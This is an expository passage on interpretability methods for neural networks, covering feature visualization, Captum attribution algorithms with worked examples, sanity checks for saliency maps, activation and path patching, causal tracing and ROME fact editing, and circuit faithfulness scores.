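They also checked whether InceptionV1 processes the pictures in the same way as photographs. They made a picture for each unit in the final layer, where each unit stands for a known class. They then fed each picture back into the network and compared its activations in every layer with those from photographs of the same class. A score of 1 means the picture is as similar to those photographs as they are to each other, and 0 means it is only as similar as photographs of different classes are. The score was close to 0 for roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

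The mismatch continued from the earliest layers, where unnatural textures could explain it, into layers that respond to parts of objects. The network can therefore reach a high activation for "cat" while processing the picture differently from photographs. The test covered only one visualization method and final-layer units, so detectors in the middle of the network might behave differently.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with control of a network can alter it so that feature visualization produces almost any picture they like, with little effect on the network's accuracy. They recommend using the method to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always alongside other evidence such as dataset examples.

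Newer methods try to make the pictures more natural, partly so that the methods work on more kinds of network. In 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues left vision transformers out of their synthetic-image tests because there was no generally accepted way to make the images for them. Colin and colleagues included vision transformers by using MACO, which fixes an image's mix of coarse and fine detail to that of a typical photograph and optimizes only how the detail is arranged.

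*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches distributions of activations instead of maximizing the target. For a detector inside the network, it collects image patches that strongly activate the detector, then optimizes a new image until its activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution to the patches'. Suppose a channel has activations of 5, 1 and 3 at three positions in the new image, and 2, 9 and 4 in a patch. VITAL matches them by rank, so it pushes the 5 towards 9, the 3 towards 4 and the 1 towards 2. An image that repeats the same eye everywhere would have more high values than the patches, so the optimizer lowers some of them.

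Matching alone would also copy irrelevant background, such as the grass in most photographs of a bird's beak, so VITAL uses attribution to weight each activation by its relevance to the detector. Görgün and colleagues report that people found the results easier to understand than earlier visualizations, including on vision transformers. But VITAL needs gradients, an attribution method and a set of real images, whereas ordinary feature visualization can start from noise with only the network. Like dataset examples, VITAL's results depend on what those images contain.

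## Attribution to inputs, layers and single neurons

Feature visualization can show what makes a detector respond, but not whether the detector affected a particular prediction. If InceptionV1 labels a photograph "labrador retriever", a researcher may want to know how much the ear detector contributed, or which pixels mattered. Researchers can use attribution to answer such questions, but they have to choose two targets, the quantity to explain and the parts of the input or network to attribute it to.

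Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Captum*, introduced an attribution library of the same name for PyTorch, a widely used framework for building neural networks. Its three groups of algorithms differ in these two targets. The definitions below follow Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, and the shapes follow Captum's *Base Classes*:

| Group | Quantity explained | Parts that share the credit | Shape of the result |
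|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | The model's output | Input features, such as pixels | Same as the input |
| Layer | The model's output | Neurons in one layer | Same as the layer |
| Neuron | One neuron's activation | Input features | Same as the input |

### Integrated gradients

Scoring each input by the gradient of the output with respect to it can miss an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets a score of 0, even though f would be 0 if x were 0.

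Their method, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a route. The user picks a baseline x′, which is an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The route runs in a straight line from the baseline to the real input x, and the score for input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the output and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the route and 0 for the second half. The integral is 0.5, the distance is 2, and x gets a credit of 1.

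The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral by computing the gradient at several points, and Sundararajan and colleagues suggest using between 20 and 300. Captum can report how far the sum of the scores is from F(x) − F(x′), and a large gap means the user needs more points. A small gap shows that the approximation is accurate, but the scores may still credit the wrong input features.

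### One network at three levels

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended the method to hidden neurons. They define the *conductance* of a neuron y as the share of the integrated-gradients credit that flows through it. For one input i, this is

Condᵢ(y) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

with both gradients taken along the same straight route. Adding these values over all inputs gives the neuron's total conductance.

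Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂

h₂ = x₂

F = h₁ × h₂

The real input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0), so the output rises from 0 to 12. At a point α along the route, x₁ = α, x₂ = 3α, h₁ = 4α and h₂ = 3α.

For primary attribution, the gradient of F with respect to x₁ is x₂, which averages 1.5 over the route. Since x₁ moves by 1, its score is 1.5. The gradient with respect to x₂ is x₁ + 2x₂, which averages 3.5, and x₂ moves by 3, so its score is 10.5.

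For layer attribution, the gradient of F with respect to h₁ is h₂, which averages 1.5. Since h₁ changes by 4, its conductance is 1.5 × 4 = 6. The gradient with respect to h₂ is h₁, which averages 2, and h₂ changes by 3, so its conductance is also 2 × 3 = 6.

Each conductance also splits between the inputs. h₁ changes by 4, of which x₁ contributes 1 and x₂ contributes 3, so h₁'s conductance of 6 splits into 1.5 from x₁ and 4.5 from x₂. All of h₂'s conductance comes from x₂.

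| | From x₁ | From x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through h₁ | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Through h₂ | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 1.5 | 10.5 | 12 |

The row totals are the layer conductances. The column totals are the primary attributions because, by the chain rule, the gradient of F with respect to an input is the sum of its gradients through each hidden neuron. This holds only if every path from the inputs to the output passes through the layer. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information past the neurons of any one MLP, so their conductances need not add up to the full change in output.

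Integrated gradients can also explain h₁'s own value, which rises from 0 to 4. The scores are then 1 for x₁ and 3 for x₂, which add up to 4. They don't have to match anything in the table because they explain a different quantity.

Captum puts both calculations for h₁ in its neuron group, but only the second, neuron integrated gradients, explains the neuron's activation. Neuron conductance explains the part of the output that passes through the neuron, so its three targets are the output, the neuron and the inputs. For a classifier, Captum's neuron conductance requires the user to choose an output class as well as a neuron, while neuron integrated gradients has no class setting.

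The name "Neuron Integrated Gradients" is also confusing because it refers to two different methods. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) introduced a faster way to calculate total conductance under that name. Captum uses this idea for what it calls layer conductance, which gives 6 and 6 here. Captum's own "Neuron Integrated Gradients" gives 1 and 3.

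Captum also offers layer integrated gradients, which moves the layer's activations in a straight line from their baseline values to their real ones. Conductance moves the input in a straight line instead, so the activations may follow a curve. Both methods satisfy completeness, and they agree in the example above because h₁ and h₂ rise steadily together. But if h₁ = x², h₂ = x and F = h₁ × h₂, with x going from 0 to 1, conductance gives h₁ two-thirds of the credit, while layer integrated gradients gives each neuron half.

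### Selecting one neuron or several

For a convolutional layer, a neuron in Captum is one channel at one position. Captum's *Neuron Attribution* uses an example layer with 12 channels on a 32 by 32 grid, where the selector (4, 1, 2) picks a single neuron. A user can target a whole channel by replacing the two position numbers with slices, which are ranges of indices. Captum then attributes the sum of the channel's 1,024 activations to the inputs and returns one set of scores, rather than a separate set for each neuron.

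The user can also supply a function that combines the layer's values in another way, such as summing only the activations in a certain range. The function has to return one number per input, much as feature visualization needs one number to maximize. The function could be a weighted sum, so the target can be a direction as well as a group of whole neurons.

Neuron conductance is an exception, and Captum's documentation tells users not to combine neurons for it. The two-input network shows why. The sum h₁ + h₂ equals x₁ + 2x₂, so integrated gradients can explain it, with scores of 1 and 6. But calculating conductance also requires the rate at which the output F changes with the sum, and that rate depends on which neuron changes. At the real input, it is 3 if the increase comes from h₁ and 4 if it comes from h₂. To score a whole channel, Dhamdhere and colleagues instead calculate each neuron's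 conductance and add the results.

### Methods that work at only some levels

Kokhlikyan and colleagues describe most layer and neuron algorithms as slight modifications of the primary ones. Captum nevertheless lists several methods at only one or two levels:

| Method | Primary | Layer | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepLIFT | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Feature ablation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
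| Conductance | No | Yes | Yes |
| Guided backpropagation | Yes | No | Yes |
| GradCAM | No | Yes | No |
| Guided GradCAM | Yes | No | No |
| Feature permutation | Yes | No | No |

DeepLIFT compares each activation with its value on a baseline input and passes the differences back through the network. Feature ablation replaces a value with a baseline value and measures how much the explained quantity changes. Both methods need only a number to explain and some values to credit, so they transfer easily between inputs, layers and single neurons. Conductance has no primary version because it measures the attribution that flows through a layer or neuron between the input and the output. Applied to the inputs themselves, it would be the same as integrated gradients.

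GradCAM depends on the layout of a convolutional layer. It takes the gradient of a class score with respect to every activation in the layer, averages the gradients within each channel, and multiplies the channel's activations by that average. Then it adds the products across channels at each position. Suppose an ear channel has activations of 2 on the left and 0 on the right, with an average gradient of 1. A snout channel has activations of 1 on the left and 3 on the right, with an average gradient of −1. The products are 2 and 0 for ears and −1 and −3 for snouts, so the position scores are 1 on the left and −3 on the right.

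The original algorithm then applies ReLU, which turns the −3 into 0. *Algorithm Descriptions* includes this step, but according to Captum's *Layer Attribution*, the software skips it unless the user asks for it. Users can also turn off the sum over channels to keep the four separate products.

GradCAM gives one score for each position in the layer's grid, and users usually stretch these scores over the image as a heatmap. The heatmap makes sense only if positions in the layer line up with positions in the image. The output of mixed5b has a 7 by 7 grid, so on a 224 by 224 image each score covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels. GradCAM can't produce a heatmap from the 1,000 class scores at the end of the network, because they have no positions.

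To get finer detail, Guided GradCAM multiplies the stretched GradCAM map by a pixel-level map from guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass. Within one of the 32 by 32 blocks, nearly all the detail comes from guided backpropagation.

Feature permutation is unusual in needing a batch of several inputs. It shuffles one feature's values among the inputs, so that 2, 5 and 9 might become 9, 2 and 5, and measures how the output changes. Captum offers it only for input features, but this seems to be a limit of the library, since one could shuffle a channel's activations among images in the same way.

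### Credit for positions and channels

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses a simpler method than integrated gradients, multiplying each neuron's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to it. Adding these products across channels gives a score for each position, but doesn't show which channels contributed to it. Adding them across positions gives a score for each channel, but doesn't show which positions the score came from.

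The position scores can differ from GradCAM's, even for the same layer and class. If a channel has activations of 4 and 0 at two positions, and gradients of 0 and 2, multiplying activation by gradient gives 0 at both positions. GradCAM first averages the gradients to 1, so its scores are 4 and 0.

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues also applied attribution between hidden layers. A user could select a channel and see which channels in an earlier layer contributed to it and which channels in a later layer it supported. The researchers preferred hidden layers to pixels partly because a pixel means little without its neighbours, and a change in brightness or contrast can alter its value without changing what the picture shows. They labelled the hidden channels with pictures from the semantic dictionary to make the attributions readable.

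They also thought that attribution between adjacent layers was more reliable because it was less affected by *path dependence*. In the two-input network, F rises from 0 to 12 whichever input moves first, but the credit each input gets depends on the order. If x₁ moves first, x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 12, whereas if x₂ moves first, x₁ gets 3 and x₂ gets 9. Integrated gradients moves both inputs together and gives x₁ 1.5 and x₂ 10.5. By contrast, h₁ is a sum, so x₁ always gets 1 and x₂ always gets 3.

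Adjacent layers are more like the second case because each new activation is close to a weighted sum of the previous ones, although ReLU and pooling make this inexact. Many such steps separate the pixels from the class score, so the route can affect the result more. For layers further apart, the researchers relied on their experience that attribution from the output to high-level features was much more consistent than attribution to the input.

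### Axioms and baselines

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a real network, so a strange heatmap could come from a flaw in the method or in the network. Sundararajan and colleagues responded by listing axioms that any good method should satisfy. One is completeness, and another is *implementation invariance*, which requires the same attributions for any two networks that give the same output on every input. Integrated gradients satisfies both. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) cites DeepLIFT as a method that fails the second. Implementation invariance is less compelling for hidden layers, since two networks with identical outputs may have no neurons in common.

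The axioms don't settle every case. If F is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value along the whole route. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order in which the inputs could change from their baseline values, gives them half each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer seems somewhat subjective.

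They had also claimed that only path methods, which add up gradients along a path from the baseline, satisfy a given set of axioms. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that this claim is false as originally intended. It relied on a theorem about sharing the cost of a project, in which extra demand never lowers the cost. A network's output can fall as an input rises, so the theorem doesn't apply to networks without a further axiom, which Lundstrom and colleagues supply. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accepts that several sets of axioms now single out integrated gradients, but notes that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

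The choice of baseline can matter just as much. With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so black pixels get no credit even in a photograph of a blackbird. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline on which the output is near zero, but many baselines can meet that condition. In the two-input network, F is 0 at both (0, 0) and (1, 0). Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the primary scores from 1.5 and 10.5 to 0 and 12, and the layer conductances from 6 and 6 to 4.5 and 7.5. Lundstrom and colleagues describe attempts to reduce this dependence, such as averaging the results from black and white baselines or using training images as baselines.

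### Sanity checks

A heatmap can look convincing just because it traces the outline of an object. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed that some attribution maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. They proposed two tests. The first replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back. The second trains a new network on shuffled labels, which it can only memorize. If a method's maps stay the same, they can't be showing what the original network learned.

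Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM failed because their maps barely changed even when the weights were random. Since GradCAM passed on its own, guided GradCAM probably failed because of its guided backpropagation component.

When the network's weights were randomized, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, but its pattern of positive and negative scores almost immediately stopped correlating with the original. The outline remains partly because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which makes the image itself visible in the map when the baseline is black. Someone who looked only at the size of each score, and not its sign, could mistake a random network's map for a real explanation. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that randomizing the weights changes the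 maps produced by methods that leave the gradients unmodified.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the choice of images had confounded the test. An image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, contains only a digit. A trained network and a random one could both reasonably highlight it, so similar maps don't necessarily mean the method is flawed. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct map was known and a random network was unlikely to find it. In one, each image combined two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted both objects for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

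Passing a randomization test also doesn't show that a method assigns credit correctly. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) showed that maps made of random noise score very well when researchers randomize a network from the output back, because noise never resembles other noise. The original failures are still a reason for caution with guided backpropagation on ordinary photographs of one object, where its map may look the same whatever the network has learned, but they don't show that the method ignores the network in general.

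### Removing the parts that receive credit

Another test is to remove a part and see whether the output changes by as much as the part's score suggests. In the two-input network, setting either h₁ or h₂ to 0 lowers the output from 12 to 0. Completeness requires the two scores to add up to 12, so no method can satisfy it and also predict the effect of both removals. Conductance gives scores of 6 and 6. Multiplying each activation by its gradient at the real input gives 12 and 12, which predicts both effects correctly but adds up to twice the output.

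Dhamdhere and colleagues removed channels from InceptionV1 one at a time and measured the drop in the class score. On 100 images, the correlation with that drop was 0.92 for activation times gradient, 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for activation alone. The researchers had warned that this test would favour activation times gradient.

Small classifiers trained on the channels that each method ranked highest were more accurate with conductance. Across four tasks with five classes each, classifiers using five channels were right 69% of the time with conductance and 57% with activation times gradient. With 20 channels, the accuracies were closer, at 88% and 84%. Conductance also found channels that mattered together, since removing an average of 3.7 of them was enough to change the network's prediction.

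Shrikumar and colleagues removed a tenth of a layer's neurons at once in a network trained on MNIST. DeepLIFT's scores predicted the resulting change in output with an average error 8% lower than conductance's in the first convolutional layer and 43% lower in the second. DeepLIFT took 15 seconds and conductance took 564, although the researchers thought better batching would speed up conductance. They still hesitated to recommend always using DeepLIFT, because it lacks implementation invariance.

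## Interventions on layers, heads, neurons and connections

Removing part of a network can test an attribution score, but it can also be used on its own. A researcher overwrites some activations while the network runs, lets the later layers compute from the new values, and measures how the output changes. A change is direct evidence that the target affects the output.

Researchers can intervene on anything in a network that software can overwrite, including directions and subspaces they have already found. The limits are that a thorough search can take too many runs and that the measured change is easy to misread.

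### Ablation and activation patching

*Ablation* deletes information by overwriting a target's activations, most simply with zeros. Suppose a neuron's value always lies between 9 and 11. Zero is far outside the range that later layers received during training, so the output may go wrong for that reason alone. Mean ablation replaces the neuron's value with its average over a set of inputs, so the new value might be 10. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that mean ablation removes what varies between the inputs and keeps what they have in common.

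*Activation patching* takes the replacement from a run on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of finding which parts of a language model complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one target, such as the output of one MLP, with its saved value.
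3. Compare the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" with those from an ordinary run on the Colosseum prompt.
4. Repeat for the other targets.

The prompt that supplies the patched activations determines what the experiment can find. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and the kind of question, whereas patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt changes only the language. A component that helps the model recognize that the answer is a place has the same role for both landmarks, so patching it from the Louvre prompt has little effect, however important the component is.

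The measured change is the *indirect effect*, which Mueller and colleagues write as

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input, z is the target, z₁ is its normal value, z₂ is the replacement and m is a measure of the output. The "do" means that the researcher sets z to z₂. If m is the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris", and patching one MLP lowers m from 5 to 2, the MLP's indirect effect is 3. Some researchers subtract in the other order, so the sign of a published effect depends on the convention.

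### Two small networks

A finer target doesn't always give more information than a coarse one. Two networks, each with one output y and two internal values, a and b, show this. Both values are normally 1, and the patch replaces them with 0.

| Network | Normal output | IE of a | IE of b | IE of both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = max(a, b) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| y = a − b | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

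In the first network, either value can keep the output at 1 by itself. A researcher who patches one value at a time would conclude that neither matters, and only the joint patch shows that the output depends on them. In the second network, the joint patch has no effect because the two changes cancel out, and only the single patches show that both values matter. Each result correctly measures the effect of a different intervention, and results at one resolution don't determine results at another.

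The direction of the patch also matters. The patches so far have damaged values in a normal run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call *noising*. In *denoising*, the network runs on the altered input and the patch restores a normal value. For max(a, b), denoising starts with both values at 0, and restoring either one raises the output to 1, so it finds both values that noising missed. For min(a, b), noising finds both values because lowering either one to 0 lowers the output, but denoising misses them because restoring only one changes nothing. For a − b, patching both values together has no effect in either direction.

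*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, takes an unchanged output after a restoring patch to mean that the relevant information was elsewhere. This doesn't follow, because in the min network restoring a alone leaves the output unchanged even though a holds half of the information the output depends on.

A successful restoration can also hide other parts of the mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in one layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back the right answer, because its saved value already reflects a normal head and normal inputs. Restoring the head alone does nothing if "Peace" is still missing. Noising finds all the parts because it tests whether the model needs each one, while denoising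 tests whether a target is enough to restore the behaviour.

### Compensation and cancellation in real models

Something like the max network occurs among attention heads. Much of the evidence comes from the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which GPT-2 Small has to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Researchers traced the answer, "Mary", to a circuit of attention heads. The last heads in the circuit, called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. When the researchers ablated a name mover, other heads that normally contribute little to the output partly compensated for its loss.

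Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of this behaviour, the "Hydra effect", in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, if a head normally adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, ablating it would lower the logit by only 0.6, because the backup adds 1.4. The head would still have a measurable effect, but it would look less than a third as important as it is. Ablating the head together with its backups would show the full effect. In the max network, compensation is complete.

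The same circuit has heads that make the right answer less likely, so their effects partly cancel those of the name movers. This makes it hard to judge how complete a circuit is. A researcher who finds half of the helpful heads and leaves out all the harmful ones may appear to have explained 100% or more of the behaviour.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) restored the MLP outputs of 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring layers together in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts. They then divided the largest effect by the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. The ratios were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 respectively, whereas purely additive effects would give a ratio of 1. Zhang and Nanda suggest that the layers may perform part of the computation jointly, or that patching a whole block stops damaged information from flowing through it.

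### The cost of a search

An exact search takes one forward pass (one run of the model) per target. Testing all the attention heads in GPT-2 Small takes 144 passes per prompt, and testing all the MLP neurons takes 36,864. Testing each position of a ten-token sentence separately multiplies these numbers by ten.

Testing sets of targets takes far more runs than testing targets one at a time. There are 10,296 pairs of heads and about 679 million pairs of neurons, and the 144 heads form about 2 × 10⁴³ sets. Researchers sometimes build up a set greedily, starting with the target that has the largest effect alone. Mueller and colleagues consider this only a partial solution, and it would fail on max(a, b), where a and b each have zero effect alone. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse targets, such as the residual stream at each layer, and refining the ones that matter. This saves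 many runs but can miss components that cancel out, as in a − b.

*Attribution patching* avoids a separate run for each target by estimating every effect from a gradient:

IE ≈ (z₁ − z₂) · ∂m/∂z

One forward pass on each of the two inputs gives all the values of z₁ and z₂, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. These three passes are enough for any number of targets. If z₂ is zero, the formula becomes activation times gradient, the attribution score that best predicted the effect of removing single channels from InceptionV1.

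Attribution patching treats the output as a straight-line function of the target. This is true for a − b, so the estimates of +1 and −1 are exact. For max(a, b) with a = 1 and b = 0.9, replacing a with 0 lowers the output by only 0.1, because the output becomes b. The gradient with respect to a is 1, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 1, which is ten times too large. It can also miss an effect entirely if the gradient is zero at the target's normal value.

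That failure also motivated integrated gradients, which averages gradients over several points. Improved versions of attribution patching do the same. Mueller and colleagues stress that gradient methods are not strictly causal, because they don't replace the activation. A researcher can use the estimates to choose promising targets and then patch those targets directly.

### Patching connections

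Patching a component changes what every later component receives from it, whereas *path patching* changes what only one of them receives. Because a transformer's residual stream is a sum, software can patch the connection from head A to head C by subtracting A's normal output from the copy of the stream that C reads and adding the replacement. All other components still read the original stream.

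This can separate two arrangements that look the same when a researcher patches whole components. Suppose a is 1 and b copies it. In one network the output is y = b, so a acts only through b, which is called mediation. In the other it is y = a × b, so a also acts directly and b amplifies it. Replacing values with 0 gives these indirect effects:

| What the patch changes | y = b | y = a × b |
|---|---|---|
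| a, for everything that reads it | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| a, only as y reads it | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows are identical, and only the patch on the direct connection shows the difference. Once coarser patches have found the components involved, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching as the last stage of the search, to test which components interact.

There are also far more connections than components, and Miller and colleagues describe a still finer target, a complete path from input to output. If we count only attention heads and let a path pass through at most one per layer, GPT-2 Small has about 23 trillion paths, because each of its 12 layers offers 13 choices (one of 12 heads, or none). Testing every path is usually impractical, and they left this approach out of their experiments.

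### Causal tracing of facts

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used denoising to find where a model recalls facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Its method, *causal tracing*, runs the model three times. The first run is normal. The second adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually stops the model from answering "Seattle". The third repeats the noisy run but restores one internal state to its value from the first. The researchers then measure how much the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

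They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, the residual stream at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. An effect this early in the prompt was surprising, though one was expected near the end, where the model is about to answer. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

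To check the role of the MLPs, Meng and colleagues restored a state but froze the later MLPs at that token to their values from the noisy run. This is a form of path patching, because the restored information can reach the output only by routes that avoid those MLPs. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing the attention modules instead did not produce this pattern. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

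Zhang and Nanda found that the evidence for particular layers depends heavily on the set-up. With 145 pairs of factual prompts, the clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL almost disappeared when they swapped the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, instead of adding noise. Across their settings, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as swapping did.

Noise may disrupt the model in ways that ordinary text doesn't, and the indirect object identification (IOI) task provides some evidence for this. On normal sentences, the name mover heads gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Exchanging the names preserved this pattern, and the heads followed the new roles. Adding noise split their attention almost evenly between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. The noise had damaged the copying mechanism as well as removing the information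 it used.

The output measure also affects the results. With swapped subjects, the ratio of effects at the subject's last token to those at its middle tokens was 4.33 when Zhang and Nanda measured probability, but 1.22 when they measured the difference between two logits. Probability can also hide harmful components. In one IOI experiment, the altered input had already reduced the probability of the correct name to 0.03, so a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03, and the search missed one such head. The logit difference has no such floor, which is one reason Zhang and Nanda prefer it.

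### Does the location of a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues tested their account with ROME, a method that alters one MLP weight matrix so that the vector for a subject produces a new fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. In a test on 10,000 records, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. But fine-tuning one layer in the ordinary way reached 99.6%, so a successful edit is by itself weak evidence that the researchers have found where a fact is stored.

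In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared causal tracing and editing results on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the causal tracing effect at several layers, then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of those layers. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects.

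Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effects raised this to 94.8%.

The first of those percentages is less impressive than it looks, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, leaving little variation among the other layers to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, and other tasks such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most on a task designed to resemble causal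 tracing, in which the edited model had to give the correct answer when the subject was noisy.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. If so, an edit at one layer may override what several others add to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact, citing evidence that reordering a transformer's layers has little effect. Hase and colleagues cite contrary evidence that swapping layers does great damage, and they leave the question open.

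"Does Localization Inform Editing?" still treats causal tracing as useful, because it drew attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. The paper concludes that tracing and editing answer different questions. This makes sense because causal tracing replaces an activation on one prompt, while ROME changes a weight matrix that the model uses on every prompt. Finding that the activation matters doesn't show that the weight matrix is the best place to make a change.

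*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) also raises doubt about what the edits change. It tested ROME on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 and found that the edits were reliable on the original wording but did much worse when the statement was reversed (symmetry) or a word was replaced with a synonym (synonymy). The paper concludes that ROME edits an association between particular words, which falls short of knowledge. It also reports that many causal traces of facts lack the pattern that Meng and colleagues described.

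### Scores for whole circuits

Researchers who propose a circuit usually test it by ablating everything else. If the full model's logit difference between the right and wrong answers is 4, and 3 remains after this ablation, the circuit's *faithfulness* is 75%. The score can exceed 100% if the ablation removes components that reduced the logit difference.

Miller and colleagues list six choices in such a test, including the resolution, whether to ablate components or connections, the replacement values and the token positions. They compared seven earlier studies, and no two made all the same choices. They then varied the choices for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small. The original study ablated components, used mean values, distinguished between token positions and reported a score of 87%. Ablating connections instead gave substantially higher scores. Scores were lower when they replaced means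 with values from individual prompts, or when they ablated at every token position. Some combinations scored above 100% and others below 0%.

The circuit's discoverers had described it as a set of connections at particular positions, so the closest test of their claim keeps those connections only at those positions and ablates all others. The median score on that test was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right answer more strongly than the full model did.

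A circuit's score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 9, and the circuit's are 2 and 6. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 200% and 67%, which average 133%. In the IOI experiments the second method also gave much higher scores, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100% can therefore hide large errors in both directions.

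Some of these disagreements reflect different definitions of the task. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token. This connection seems unnecessary when its values are replaced with those from another input, because the positions are the same and nothing changes, but replacing the values with zeros removes the positions and the model fails.

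Earlier researchers had counted this connection as part of the correct circuit and concluded that three automatic search methods performed imperfectly. But the searches used replacement values from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to define the correct circuit, and adapted the methods to search over connections, all three recovered it perfectly. For this kind of target, which circuit is correct depends partly on the method. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include the mechanism for producing any name at all, and mean ablation suits one who wants only the choice between names.

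### Distinguishing token positions

Automatic searches usually make one decision per connection for the whole sentence. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows two ways this goes wrong. If a connection has an effect of +5 at one token and −5 at another, the sum is 0 and the search drops it, just as the joint patch misses both values in a − b. A connection with an effect of 1 at each of eight tokens also outranks one with an effect of 6 at a single token, even though the second has the largest effect at any one token.

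Both problems were common on the IOI task in GPT-2 Small. Haklay and colleagues ranked connections by attribution patching, once allowing cancellation between positions and once preventing it. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, whereas rankings made in the same way from different data samples differed by only 3.9%. A similar comparison for the second problem gave 17.5% and 3.6%.

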